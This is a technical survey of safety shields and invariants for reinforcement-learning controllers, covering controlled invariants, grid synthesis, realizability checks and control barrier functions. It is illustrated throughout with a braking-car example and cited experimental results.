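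If a system has finitely many states, an algorithm can compute a shield that allows every safe action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the standard method, which first marks the unsafe states. It then marks every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this second step until it finds no more. The unmarked states are the largest set from which a shield can keep the system safe. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) extend the method to limits on acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), which depend on several past positions. Their systems also have finitely many states.

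The result is the best possible only for the model the algorithm was given. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield forbids an action only if some environment consistent with its simplified model could then violate the specification. The real environment may never do so, which means the shield may forbid safe actions, and it usually forbids more actions when the model is cruder.

With continuous states, the invariant a verifier can find is often much smaller than the largest one. Looking further ahead can make up for some of the difference. Goodall and Belardinelli allow an action if the fallback controller could then return the system to the invariant within N steps without passing through an unsafe state. For the car, we could start from the invariant "v = 0 and d ≥ 0", which contains only states where the car is at rest. With N = 3, the shield would allow any action that leaves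 the car at no more than 24 m/s and with enough room to stop under full braking. Up to that speed, this is the same test as v² ≤ 16d. The states from which the fallback controller can safely return within N steps form a larger invariant, so the theorem applies as before. However, the shield has to simulate several steps for each decision.

### Revel and the updated invariant

Early shields stayed the same throughout training. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, argued that a fixed shield can hold a learner back, and they built a system called Revel that improves the shield as the learner improves. Their aim was to keep every controller safe during training as well as the final one. (Zhu and colleagues had already used a verified program as a fallback for a neural network, but only once the network was trained.)

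Revel uses the rule from the theorem, where f is a neural network and g is a piecewise linear controller, which applies a different linear formula in each region of the state space. The test computes a worst-case successor set, which must contain every state that the environment could produce from the current state and the proposed action. If this set lies inside the invariant, Revel executes the network's action. Otherwise, it executes the action chosen by g.

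Training starts with a handmade fallback controller and its invariant, and then repeats three steps:

1. Lifting trains a neural network to imitate the current fallback controller g. Together with g and its invariant, the network forms a shielded controller.
2. Updating improves the network by ordinary reinforcement learning. The fallback controller and the invariant stay fixed, so the theorem covers every intermediate version of the network.
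3. Projecting looks for a new piecewise linear controller that behaves as much like the shielded network as possible, and proves it safe with a new invariant.

For the third step, Revel splits a region in two and fits a linear controller to each half. Each time it adjusts a controller's coefficients, it moves them back into a box of values that a verifier has proved safe. No step requires a proof about the neural network. At the time, state-of-the-art tools could not verify any network from Revel's benchmarks within half an hour.

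In the car example, an update might replace the gentle fallback and the invariant v² ≤ 8d with full braking and v² ≤ 16d. The network could then keep the car's speed constant in state (50, 20), which the old shield blocked. Changing invariants during a run can be dangerous because the new one may not contain the current state. Each of Revel's invariants contains all the initial states, so a training run that begins after the change starts inside the new invariant.

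Anderson and colleagues tested Revel on ten simulated control problems, including cruise control, a pendulum and several obstacle courses. They compared it with a version of Revel that never updated its shield and with two established learning methods: DDPG, trained with a penalty for safety violations, and CPO, designed for safe exploration. DDPG and CPO each violated the safety condition on eight of the ten problems. On the pendulum, DDPG averaged 92 violations per training run and CPO 9,906. Revel rules out such violations as long as its worst-case model is right.

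Revel kept its controllers safe without losing much performance. It matched or beat DDPG on seven problems. It did better than CPO on four and slightly worse on two. It also beat the fixed shield on four problems, two of them by a wide margin. In the cruise-control task, the cars trained with DDPG and CPO crashed. The car with the fixed shield was the first to slow down behind the car in front, while the car trained with Revel closed the gap faster and braked later.

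Computing new shields took an average of 87% of the training time on eight of the problems. On the slowest, one of the obstacle courses, it took almost eight hours, compared with 72 minutes for the network. Cruise control and the pendulum have simpler safety conditions, and their shield updates took less than two minutes each.

The guarantees in the experiments were also narrower than the theorem's. The safety conditions covered a bounded time, and the researchers wrote each worst-case model by hand and kept it fixed during training. They named the fixed model as a limitation.

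### Learned models and guarantees with a probability

Goodall and Belardinelli do not require a known model. Their system learns how actions change the state from its own experience, using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. For each proposed action, the shield calculates regions that should contain the next N states with high probability. It allows the action if none of these regions overlaps the unsafe set and the last one lies inside the invariant. The fallback controller and its invariant must still be available before training starts, and unlike Revel's, they do not change.

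The conclusion is correspondingly weaker. If the shield accepts a risk of at most ε at each step, the total risk over T steps can be as high as Tε. In one experiment, ε was 0.0001 and a run had 1,000 steps, so the proof guarantees only a 90% probability of safety. The guarantee also requires the learned model to estimate its own uncertainty correctly. Early in training it did not, and some runs violated the safety condition. By the end of training, the shielded system was safe in every evaluation run on all ten tasks.

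A shield that limits the risk of each decision without tracking the total can let the total risk exceed the limit. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which the probability of reaching a bad state within four steps must not exceed 10%. Taking a certain risky action once stays within this limit, but taking it repeatedly exceeds it. A shield that only checks whether the limit could still be met from now on allows the action every time. In the original theorem, staying inside the invariant at each step is enough, because safe actions add no risk that could accumulate.

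Like Revel, *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) changes the invariant during learning, enlarging it as data comes in. It separates growing the set from certifying it, and the shield can take its safe actions from the certified version alone. This guarantee also holds only with a certain probability.

Even with these changes, the invariant must be large enough to be useful. Goodall and Belardinelli also tested their shield on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state components that is supposed to hop forward without falling. The robot never fell and collected the full bonus for staying upright, but the shield intervened at every step, so the fallback controller chose all the actions. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the quality of the fallback controller and the size of the invariant, and describe finding large enough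 invariants for such systems as an open problem.

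## When every state needs at least one safe action

The shield in the previous section came with a fallback controller, which supplied a safe action in every state of the invariant. A designer often starts with only a set of states and a range of actions, and no controller. If every state in the set has at least one action that leads to a state in the set, some controller can keep the system there. A set with this property is called a controlled invariant.

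### Who chooses first

The statement that a system stays in a set I can mean different things, depending on who chooses what, and in which order:

- Closure under a fixed controller g: for every state s in I, the action g(s) leads back into I.
- Controlled invariance: for every state s in I, there is an action that leads back into I.
- Robust controlled invariance: for every state s in I, there is an action that leads back into I whatever the disturbance turns out to be.

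For the car, the set v² ≤ 16d is not closed under the threshold controller, which holds the car's speed for too long. The set is still a controlled invariant, because full braking keeps the car in it. Any controlled invariant is closed under a controller that picks a safe action for each state in the set. If the set also contains all the initial states and no unsafe state, it is an inductive invariant of the closed loop with that controller.

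Disturbances make the condition harder to meet. Suppose the slope of the road can change the car's acceleration by up to 1 m/s² in either direction. If the car has 25 m left and is moving at 20 m/s, full braking may then slow it at only 7 m/s². At the next step it would have 8.5 m left and be moving at 13 m/s, but it would need more than 10 m to stop. So v² ≤ 16d is not a robust controlled invariant, but v² ≤ 14d is, because full braking always slows the car at 7 m/s² or more.

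Which sets are invariant also depends on whether the controller knows the disturbance when it acts. Let a point x on a line move to x + a + w, where the controller picks any real number a and the disturbance w lies between −1 and 1. The interval from −1 to 1 is a robust controlled invariant, since the action a = −x moves the point to w. This is the only safe action, because the possible successors fill an interval of length 2 and any other a would put some of them outside. No action keeps the point in the smaller interval from −0.5 to 0.5 for every w, but a controller that could measure w first could do so by choosing a = −x − w, which moves the point to 0.

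### A fork in the road

If two sets are controlled invariants, so is their union. A state in the union belongs to at least one of the two sets, and the action that keeps the system in that set also keeps it in the union.

The intersection of two controlled invariants, by contrast, may not be a controlled invariant. Suppose that at a fork, the action "left" leads to a place L and "right" leads to a place R, and the system can stay at L or R forever. The sets {fork, L} and {fork, R} are both controlled invariants, because each has an action at the fork that keeps the system inside the set. Their intersection contains only the fork, and it is not a controlled invariant because both actions leave it.

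This can't happen with a fixed controller, because an action that keeps the system in both sets also keeps it in their intersection. But at the fork, each set needs a different action.

A designer who handles safety requirements separately can end up with states where no action satisfies all of them. For example, one controlled invariant might protect the gap to the car ahead and another the gap to the car behind. In a state that belongs to both invariants, protecting the first gap may require braking while protecting the second requires keeping the speed. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe such states as a fundamental problem with most shields in the literature.

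The fork also has no smallest controlled invariant. If the system starts at the fork, {fork, L} and {fork, R} are both controlled invariants containing the initial state, and removing a state from either set would break one of those properties. A largest controlled invariant that avoids the unsafe set always exists, because the union of all such invariants is itself one. No controller can guarantee safety from a state outside it.

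### Discarding states with no way to stay

One way to find the largest controlled invariant is to start with too many states and discard the bad ones. Let K₀ be the set of all states that are not unsafe. In each round, discard every state that has no action leading back into the current set:

Kₙ₊₁ = the states in Kₙ with at least one action that leads into Kₙ.

No round discards a state in the largest controlled invariant, because each of these states has an action that keeps the system in that invariant. If a round discards nothing, the remaining set is a controlled invariant, so it is the largest one. The algorithm for finite systems in the previous section works this way, and it finishes because there are only finitely many states to discard.

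For the car, K₀ contains all states with d ≥ 0. Full braking leaves the car both slower and further from the obstacle than any other action, so a state survives n rounds exactly when a fully braking car does not crash within n seconds. A car that is still moving after n seconds of full braking has covered nv − 4n² metres. The set Kₙ therefore consists of the states with

- d ≥ v²/16, if v ≤ 8n, and
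- d ≥ nv − 4n², if v > 8n.

The straight line d = nv − 4n² touches the stopping-distance curve d = v²/16 at v = 8n and runs below it everywhere else. At higher speeds, states between the line and the curve cannot avoid a crash, but the first n rounds have not removed them. After three rounds, for example, a car 62 m away at 32 m/s is still in the set, even though it needs 64 m to stop and crashes in the fourth second.

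The vertical gap between the line and the curve is (v − 8n)²/16 metres, which is positive for every speed above 8n. The rounds remove the same states as in the earlier strengthening example, and again the process never finishes if speed is unbounded. With a top speed of 40 m/s, five rounds are enough, and a sixth removes nothing.

Even without a top speed, the sets Kₙ shrink towards v² ≤ 16d, and the states that survive every round are exactly the largest controlled invariant. In some other systems, a state can survive every round without belonging to a controlled invariant. Suppose a state has actions numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and action n leads into a corridor that ends in an unsafe state after n steps. The state is never discarded, because some corridor is always longer than the number of rounds so far, even though every action eventually leads to an unsafe state. This can't happen if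 the update rule is continuous, the set of safe states is closed, and the range of actions is closed and bounded, as is the case for the car.

### Grids over the state space

The process is sure to stop if the designer first divides a bounded region of the state space into finitely many cells. The designer then repeatedly discards any cell for which no single action takes every state in it into the remaining cells. The cells left at the end form a controlled invariant, because each state can use its cell's action. This invariant may be smaller than the largest one, since a single bad state is enough to rule out a whole cell.

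Suppose the grid for the car covers distances up to 200 m and speeds up to 20 m/s, with cells 5 m long and 4 m/s high. If the lowest row covers speeds from 0 to 4 m/s, the process discards every cell. It first discards the cells that begin at d = 0, because each contains cars that touch the obstacle while still moving. Each cell that begins at 5 m contains moving cars exactly 5 m away, and even the slowest of them end up less than 5 m away, where no cells remain, so the process discards these cells too. It discards every later column for the same reason, up to 200 m. Smaller cells only delay this outcome, because the lowest row still puts parked cars and creeping cars in the same cell.

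Giving v = 0 a row of its own solves the problem. The process then ends with these cells:

| Speed (m/s) | Remaining cells start at (m) | Stopping distance at the row's top speed (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 to 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 to 12 | 15 | 9 |
| 12 to 16 | 20 | 16 |
| 16 to 20 | 35 | 25 |

At 20 m/s, a second of full braking brings the car 16 m closer and slows it into the row from 8 to 12 m/s, where the remaining cells start at 15 m. The car therefore needs at least 31 m, which rounds up to 35 m at the next cell boundary. With cells 1 m long, the limit in the top row falls to exactly 25 m. But a car at 17 m/s is in the same row, so it also needs 25 m on this grid, even though it could stop in about 18 m.

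Finer grids are practical for two state components but not for many. With 100 intervals per component, the car needs 10,000 cells. A drone with three position and three velocity components needs 10¹², and the 11 components of the hopping robot from the previous section would need 10²². *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems*, a student thesis that computed shields on such grids, found that a coarse grid could leave no safe action at the system's starting position. Because finer grids take more memory, the thesis describes the technique as most useful for state spaces with few dimensions and fixed bounds.

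A change of coordinates can reduce the number of cells. For the car, let the spare distance m = d − v²/16 be the distance left after braking fully to a stop. Full braking leaves m unchanged, so a car that brakes fully never leaves the set m ≥ 0. In the coordinates m and v, the single cell m ≥ 0 is the largest controlled invariant, even if the car has no top speed. In the original coordinates, the edge of this set is a curve, which a grid of rectangles can only approximate.

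Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) use such a transformation in a shield. The shield's grid lies in the transformed state space, so the shield transforms each observation before looking up the safe actions. Finding a good transformation is difficult. For the car, the spare distance was easy to write down only because we already knew the answer.

A single large cell also provides little information about which actions besides full braking are safe. The spare distance another action uses up depends on the speed, so a shield meant to allow more actions still has to distinguish speeds.

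### Safe actions in numbers

The spare distance also gives a compact formula for the car's safe action set. If the car accelerates at a for one second, it loses

(1 + a/8) × (distance covered in that second)

metres of spare distance. The formula holds whether or not the car comes to rest within the second. Full braking makes the first factor zero, and at constant speed the car loses exactly the distance it covers. An acceleration is safe if the loss is at most m.

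At 50 m and 20 m/s, the spare distance is 25 m. Accelerating at the previous section's limit of 1.61 m/s² uses almost all of it, since 1.2 × 20.8 is just under 25. The table shows how the safe action set shrinks as the car gets closer at the same speed. The last column gives the set's share of the full range from −8 to +2 m/s².

| Distance (m) | Spare distance (m) | Safe accelerations (m/s²) | Share of the range |
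|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | −8 to 1.61 | 96% |
| 40 | 15 | −8 to −1.73 | 63% |
| 30 | 5 | −8 to −5.67 | 23% |
| 26 | 1 | −8 to −7.51 | 4.9% |
| 25.1 | 0.1 | −8 to −7.95 | 0.5% |
| 25 | 0 | only −8 | 0% |

At 25 m, on the boundary of the invariant, exactly one action out of a continuum is safe. A shield that searches by trying 100 random accelerations finds at least one safe action 99% of the time at 26 m, but only 39% of the time at 25.1 m. At 25 m the probability is zero, however many accelerations it tries.

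A coarse grid of actions can fail even earlier. If the shield tests only −7.5, −6.5 and so on up to 1.5 m/s², it finds no safe action at 26 m, because even −7.5 is slightly too gentle. The car could still stop with a metre to spare if it braked harder.

Adding −8 to the list solves the problem for the car, because its emergency action is always at the end of the range. For the point on a line that moves to x + a + w, the only safe action is a = −x, which can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so a fixed list would miss it in almost every state. Sampling can therefore find safe actions, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

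### Checking in advance and choosing the nearest safe action

Kim and colleagues handle continuous actions by describing the safe ones with formulas instead of listing them. Their simplest example is an agent at position x between 0 and 1 that moves to x + a, where a is between −1 and 1. The agent must never go below zero, which rules out every a < −x. A solver can reason about this inequality for all x and a at once.

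Before the shield runs, a program checks whether the requirements are realizable, meaning that for every observation the environment could produce, some action satisfies all the requirements. This has the same "for every, there is" form as controlled invariance. Kim and colleagues call a shield that can always supply such an action a proper shield. Their requirements can also refer to past steps, which in general could keep the check from finishing. To avoid this, they assume deterministic motion and restrict how formulas can refer to the past.

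The main test used a simulated robot that has to reach a target in an unfamiliar room. It measures distances to obstacles with 23 laser beams, and in each step it turns by a continuous angle and then drives a continuous distance. The collision rules forbid a right turn if any beam measures an obstacle closer than a precomputed threshold, and likewise for left turns. They also limit how far the robot may drive towards an obstacle.

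In this model the robot has no momentum, so if it is clear of obstacles it can always obey the collision rules by standing still. But shielded robots tended to get stuck, moving back and forth until time ran out. Kim and colleagues therefore added a loop rule, which forbids repeating an action in the same place within a certain number of steps. The shield divides positions and actions into cells to decide what counts as a repetition.

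Realizability is a concern under the loop rule because a robot in a tight spot may use up all its permitted actions. Kim and colleagues ran 500 test episodes for each of several settings. With a memory of 100 steps and the coarsest division of actions, the shield ran out of permitted actions in 336 episodes. With the same memory and the finest division, it never ran out in the 500 episodes, but the realizability check showed that it could.

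If the controller proposes a forbidden action, the shield replaces it with the nearest permitted one, a step called projection. For the agent on the line at x = 0.4, a proposal of −0.7 becomes −0.4. For the robot, "nearest" means the most similar turn. An earlier version of the paper (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a time limit for this search. If the optimiser exceeds the limit, the shield uses whatever permitted action a solver finds, so safety doesn't depend on finding the nearest one.

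Kim and colleagues tested five controllers, with 100 runs for each of five random seeds. Without a shield, the four ordinary controllers collided in 1% to 4% of runs. The fifth, which received no data from the laser beams, collided in 78%. With the collision rules, no controller collided. With the loop rule added as well, the fifth controller collided in 1% of runs. Kim and colleagues attribute these crashes to the robot's incomplete view of its surroundings and expect more beams to prevent them. The guarantee covers the measured distances, which don't include an obstacle between two beams.

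The shield barely reduced performance. With the collision rules alone, the success rates of the four ordinary controllers changed by at most one percentage point, and with the loop rule they were two to three points higher than without a shield. Choosing the nearest action added at most another two points for these controllers, but it raised the blind controller's success rate from 47% to 69%. In a second test, four simulated agents had to swap sides without getting too close to each other. Collisions occurred in 34% to 47% of runs without the shield and in none with it, and the success rate rose from 53–66% to at least 93%.

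The method's weak point is speed. The paper gives no solver times, but in a comparison of shielding methods, Kim and colleagues mark their own as unsuitable for real-time use and call the time needed to find a safe alternative an open problem. A related method can do such calculations quickly. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 0.157 milliseconds per output on 13 other specifications, and about 0.17 milliseconds when the output had to be as close as possible to the proposed one. These times don't carry over to the robot, whose requirements involve 23 distance measurements and a memory of past steps.

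Choosing the safe action nearest to the proposal can lead to harsher braking later. Suppose a controller always proposes +2 m/s², starting 50 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. The shield reduces this only slightly, to 1.61 m/s², and the car uses up all its spare distance in one second. After that, only full braking is safe, so the car brakes at −8 m/s² for about three seconds until it stops with its bumper at the obstacle.

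### Finitely many test points

Another approach is to show that testing a few actions settles the question for all of them. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) does this for systems modelled partly or entirely by a neural network. The network predicts the next state, and the controller is still to be found.

Their algorithm discards boxes of states in rounds, like the grid method above. It starts with the whole permitted region as one box. A box passes if some action takes all its states into the boxes that remain. If a box fails, the algorithm cuts it in half and tests the halves, so it uses small boxes only where larger ones fail. It discards a failing box only once the box is smaller than a chosen limit.

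The car's grid shows how the algorithm avoids trying every action. Take the cell with distances from 40 to 45 m and speeds from 16 to 20 m/s. After one second at acceleration a, the car is somewhere in the box with

- distances from 20 − a/2 to 29 − a/2, and
- speeds from 16 + a to 20 + a.

As the acceleration a increases, the box slides across the grid. Whether it lies within the remaining cells can change only when one of its edges crosses a grid line. Between −8 and +2 m/s², this happens at −4, −2 and 0. These values divide the range into four intervals, and it is enough to test one acceleration from each, for example −6, −3, −1 and 1.

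Only −6 passes. It leads to speeds between 10 and 14 m/s at 23 m or more, and the remaining cells in those rows start at 15 and 20 m. With −3, some cars end up faster than 16 m/s at about 22 m, and the cells in that row start at 35 m. The four tests show that −8 to −4 m/s² is safe for the whole cell and that nothing above −4 passes. A car in the worst corner of the cell, at 40 m and 20 m/s, could safely use anything up to −1.73 m/s², so the coarse grid rules out some safe actions.

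This works because the edges of the box depend linearly on the action. A neural network is not linear, but existing tools can compute linear upper and lower bounds on its outputs, which Ye and colleagues use for the edges. The bounds get looser as the range of actions gets wider, so the algorithm can divide the range into slices and bound each one separately. With two action components, the crossing points become lines that cut the action range into polygons, and the algorithm tests one point in each polygon.

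The boxes that remain at the end form a controlled invariant, whatever box size the user chooses. A second algorithm collects states that are certainly outside the largest controlled invariant, because every action takes them out of the permitted region or to states it has already collected. Some boxes are in neither set and stay undecided.

Ye and colleagues ran two examples on a desktop computer with a graphics card. In the first, a small network modeled a car steering within its lane at 6 m/s, with its steering angle limited to 5° or 10°. Computing the controlled invariant took less than 4 seconds even at the finest resolution, which allowed up to 1,024 intervals per state component. In the second, a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons modeled a turbulent flow, and the controller had to keep a drifting object within a square. Computing the invariant took 80 seconds at 1,024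 intervals per component and 34 minutes at 4,096. In both examples, the undecided region shrank as the resolution became finer.

Both examples have only two state components, so they don't show how well the method works in higher dimensions, where the number of boxes can grow as quickly as in an ordinary grid. The result also applies only to the network, not to the car or the flow that the network approximates. Ye and colleagues leave disturbances to future work, so they prove controlled invariance but not robust controlled invariance.

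### When the check fails

A failed check can mean that no controller could keep the system safe or that the method was too coarse to find one. The two algorithms of Ye and colleagues help distinguish these cases. If an initial state lies in the undecided region, a finer resolution may show which case applies. If it lies in the region that is certainly outside, no controller can keep the system safe from that state, and the designer has to change the system or the requirements.

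To know what to change, the designer needs to know why the check failed. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, search for a short sequence of moves by the environment that leads to a violation whatever the shield does. In their example, the environment picks an integer x in each step and the shield answers with an integer y, under two rules:

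- If x < 2, then y must be greater than 1 in the next step.
- If x ≥ 2, then y must be smaller than x in the same step.

The environment wins by playing 1 and then 2. In the second step, y must be greater than 1 and smaller than 2, and no integer is. The explanation shows how the rules conflict and suggests a remedy in this case. If y could be any real number, the shield could always answer 1.5.

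Sometimes no fixed sequence of moves lets the environment win, but it can still win by reacting to the shield's responses. The method can also search for explanations of this kind, up to a chosen number of steps, but they are harder to read.

For a physical system, the remedy may be a different starting condition or better hardware. A car that starts 24 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s is one metre short of its stopping distance. It would be safe if it started at 19.5 m/s, or if its brakes could slow it at 8.4 m/s². Reading the state more often would not help, because the car crashes even if it brakes fully from the start.

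Requirements that are not about safety can be relaxed. The robot's loop rule, for example, exists to save time. A designer could shorten the rule's memory or divide the actions more finely, and then repeat the check. The designer could also make the rule a soft constraint, which the solver satisfies only if the other rules allow it. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues use soft constraints to choose among safe outputs and note that these don't affect correctness, since every output must still satisfy the hard constraints.

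A check can also fail because it covers states that the system will never visit. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their check may be too cautious for this reason. For the car, the requirement that the next distance be at least zero is not realizable over all states with d ≥ 0, since no action can stop a car in time when it is 1 m away at 20 m/s. The designer can instead assume v² ≤ 16d in the current state and require it in the next one. Full braking always meets this requirement, so the check passes. The designer must then also check that every initial state satisfies v² ≤ 16d.

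## Barrier functions and what happens between control decisions

The set v² ≤ 16d consists of the states where the function E = v² − 16d is at most zero. A barrier function, also known as a barrier certificate, is a real-valued function E of the state whose set E ≤ 0 is an inductive invariant. It turns the three conditions into inequalities, which a solver can check or even use to find E:

- E(s) ≤ 0 for every initial state s,
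- E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s, and
- E(s′) ≤ 0 whenever E(s) ≤ 0 and s → s′.

For systems that move in steps, *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) replaces the third condition with a simpler but stronger one, E(s′) ≤ E(s) for every step. Full braking meets it because it leaves v² − 16d unchanged. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Breeden, Garg and Panagou, 2021) uses a condition between these two in strength, E(s′) ≤ (1 − γ)E(s) with 0 < γ ≤ 1. For the car, E is −16 times the spare distance, so γ is the largest share of the spare distance that the car may use up in one second. At 50 m and 20 m/s, the car has 25 m to spare and uses up 20 m of it in one second if it keeps its speed, so γ must be at least 0.8 to allow this.

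Checking only the states where E = 0 is not enough when the state changes in discrete steps, because a step can jump over that boundary. For example, the threshold controller takes the car in one step from (42, 20), where E = −272, to (22, 20), where E = 48.

### From steps to differential equations

Between two decisions, a real car moves continuously. A differential equation describes such motion by giving the rate of change of each state component. The car's distance falls at the rate v, and its speed changes at the rate a. There is no next state, so the third condition has to concern the rate at which E changes along the motion, written Ė. To calculate it, we multiply each component's rate of change by the partial derivative of E with respect to that component, and add the results. For the car,

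Ė = 2v · a + (−16) · (−v) = 2v(a + 8).

Under full braking, the rate of change of E is zero, so E stays constant at every moment, not just from one second to the next. Calculating this rate, known as the Lie derivative, does not require solving the differential equation. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) based a verification method on this calculation that never computes the reachable states.

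Three conditions on Ė are common:

- Ė ≤ 0 in every state. E never increases, so it cannot become positive.
- Ė < 0 in every state with E = 0. To become positive, E would have to pass through zero, but it is falling there.
- Ė ≤ −cE in every state, for a constant c > 0. Inside the set, −cE is positive, so E may grow, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero.

The last condition comes from Kong, He and colleagues (2013), in *Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems*. They prove it sound by solving the inequality, which gives E(t) ≤ E(0)e^(−ct), so E stays at or below zero if it starts there.

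A hot plate shows how the conditions differ. It starts at 20 °C, must never exceed 100 °C, and at temperature x warms at a rate of 90 − x degrees per minute. Its temperature rises towards 90 °C, so it is safe. The obvious candidate for a barrier function, E = x − 95, violates the first condition because E increases as the plate warms. No quadratic function works either. To satisfy the first condition, it would have to be lowest at 90 °C and symmetric around that point, so if it is at most zero at 20 °C, it is also at most zero at 160 °C, which is unsafe.

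The temperature x of a second plate changes at the rate (90 − x)(110 − x)/20, so above 110 °C it rises without limit. The table compares four barrier functions, all of which describe invariants.

| System and barrier function | Ė ≤ 0 everywhere | Ė < 0 where E = 0 | Ė ≤ −cE everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plate, x − 95 | no | yes | yes |
| First plate, x − 90 | no | no | yes |
| Second plate, x − 95 | no | yes | no |
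| Fully braking car, v² − 16d | yes | no | no |

Kong and colleagues present their condition as less conservative than the first one. It is less conservative inside the set, but outside, where E is positive, it requires E to fall. The second plate fails this requirement because it gets hotter above 110 °C, and the car fails it because its E never changes. The strict boundary condition applies only on the boundary, so it usually admits the most invariants within a given family of functions, such as polynomials of a fixed degree. However, it rules out any set with a resting state on its boundary, such as a car parked with its bumper at the obstacle.

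The first condition is the easiest to solve. At each state it is a linear inequality in the unknown coefficients of E, so any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution. Problems with this property are called convex, and efficient solvers exist for many of them, including the search for polynomial barrier functions. Kong's condition is also convex if the user fixes c in advance. The boundary condition is not convex, because the states it applies to depend on E. Prajna and Jadbabaie therefore suggest starting from a solution of the first condition and improving it iteratively under the boundary condition.

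### Why the boundary condition must be strict

The original theorem of Prajna and Jadbabaie requires only Ė ≤ 0 where E = 0, which is not enough to guarantee safety. Suppose a point moves right along a line at speed 1, starting at x = −1, and every x ≥ 1 is unsafe. Let E = x³, which is negative at the start and positive in the unsafe set. Its rate of change is 3x², which is zero at x = 0, the only state with E = 0. This example meets all the theorem's conditions, but the point reaches the unsafe set after two seconds.

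The proof wrongly assumes that E cannot become positive if its rate of change is zero whenever E is zero. The curve x³ is flat at x = 0, so E stops changing for an instant even though the point keeps moving. This function fails all three conditions above. Taheri and colleagues state the theorem with the strict inequality, but *Verification of Quantum Systems using Barrier Certificates* (2023) still uses the non-strict boundary condition.

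The non-strict version is sound under two extra assumptions. First, the gradient of E must not vanish where E = 0, which rules out E = x³. Second, the velocity must be locally Lipschitz, which means roughly that it must not change too abruptly from one state to the next. Without the second assumption, a point that starts at x = 0 and moves with velocity ∛x could either stay there forever or move off to the right, since both motions satisfy the equation.

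Another solution is to examine higher derivatives. If the first derivative of E is zero at a boundary state, the sign of the first non-zero derivative determines whether the system leaves the set, as *Differential Equation Invariance Axiomatization* (2019) explains. For x³, the first and second derivatives are zero at x = 0 and the third is 6, so the system leaves the set. *Computing Semi-algebraic Invariants for Polynomial Dynamical Systems* (2011) gives an example in the plane where the motion at one boundary point is tangent to the boundary, and the second derivative, 8, determines which side the system moves to. For polynomial systems and polynomial E, finitely many derivatives are enough, according to *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets* (2020).

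A computer can also check the theorem itself. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof checker Lean to prove that its conditions imply safety. In one of its examples, a controller pulls a point (x, y) towards the origin, and the barrier function is E = x² + y² − 1. On the unit circle, the controller contributes at most −1 to Ė. The system's own motion contributes one term of at most 0.7 and another that is never positive. Ė is therefore at most −0.3 everywhere on the circle, which meets the strict condition.

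### Control barrier functions

So far the controller was fixed. A control barrier function leaves the action open, in the same way that a controlled invariant does. It requires that in every state with E ≤ 0, some available action achieves

Ė ≤ −cE.

More generally, any increasing function of −E that is zero at zero can take the place of −cE. For the car, with spare distance m, the inequality becomes 2v(a + 8) ≤ 16cm, or

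a ≤ 8cm/v − 8.

Full braking always satisfies this inside the set, so v² − 16d is a control barrier function. The constant c determines how early the car has to brake. At a distance of 50 m and a speed of 20 m/s, the acceleration limit is +2 m/s² for c = 1 but −3 m/s² for c = 0.5.

The inequality is linear in the action, as it is for any system whose rates of change depend linearly on the action. A shield can therefore find the permitted action nearest to the proposed one by solving a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. This speed is one reason the method is popular in robotics.

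Some functions that correctly describe the safe states cannot serve as control barrier functions. For example, the rate of change of E = −d is v, which no action can influence at that moment. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (Liu, Xiao and Belta, 2025) describes the usual solution, the high-order control barrier function, which applies the barrier condition twice. For the car, it first limits the speed in proportion to the distance, for example v ≤ 0.4d. It then requires an action that preserves this inequality. At the boundary, the action must satisfy a ≤ −0.4v, which the brakes can achieve at speeds up to 20 m/s. The resulting set is easy to derive but cautious. At 20 m/s, it requires a distance of 50 m, twice the stopping distance.

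### The gap between samples

For c = 1, the inequality allows acceleration up to +2 m/s², but accelerating at that rate for one second from 50 m and 20 m/s leads to (29, 22), where a crash is unavoidable. The inequality holds when the controller reads the state, but it fails as soon as the car speeds up. A controller that updated its action continuously would reduce the acceleration immediately, but the car's controller holds its action for a full second, and by then E has risen from −400 to 20. Breeden and colleagues point out that satisfying the inequality only at the sampling times is not sufficient for safety.

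Proofs about steps have the opposite weakness, because they can miss unsafe states between readings. Suppose a point moves around a circle once per second, starting at (1, 0), and a controller reads its position once per second. The point is at (1, 0) at every reading, so it never moves in the sampled model, and the set containing only this state is closed under steps. If (−1, 0) is unsafe, the proof still succeeds, even though the point passes through it half a second after every reading. A condition on Ė would expose the problem, because the point leaves any small disc around (1, 0).

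This second problem does not affect the car because the car never reverses. If its distance is at least zero at the end of a second, it was at least zero throughout that second.

Breeden and colleagues close the gap with a margin. Let T be the time between decisions and let η ≥ 0 be an upper bound on the second derivative of E during that time, whatever the action. At each decision, the controller must choose an action with

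Ė ≤ −γE/T − ηT/2.

After a time τ within the period, E has grown by at most Ėτ + ητ²/2. Substituting the bound on Ė gives

E(τ) ≤ (1 − γτ/T)E(0) − ητ(T − τ)/2.

If E(0) ≤ 0, neither term on the right is positive, so E stays at or below zero until the next decision. By induction over the decisions, E stays at or below zero for all time.

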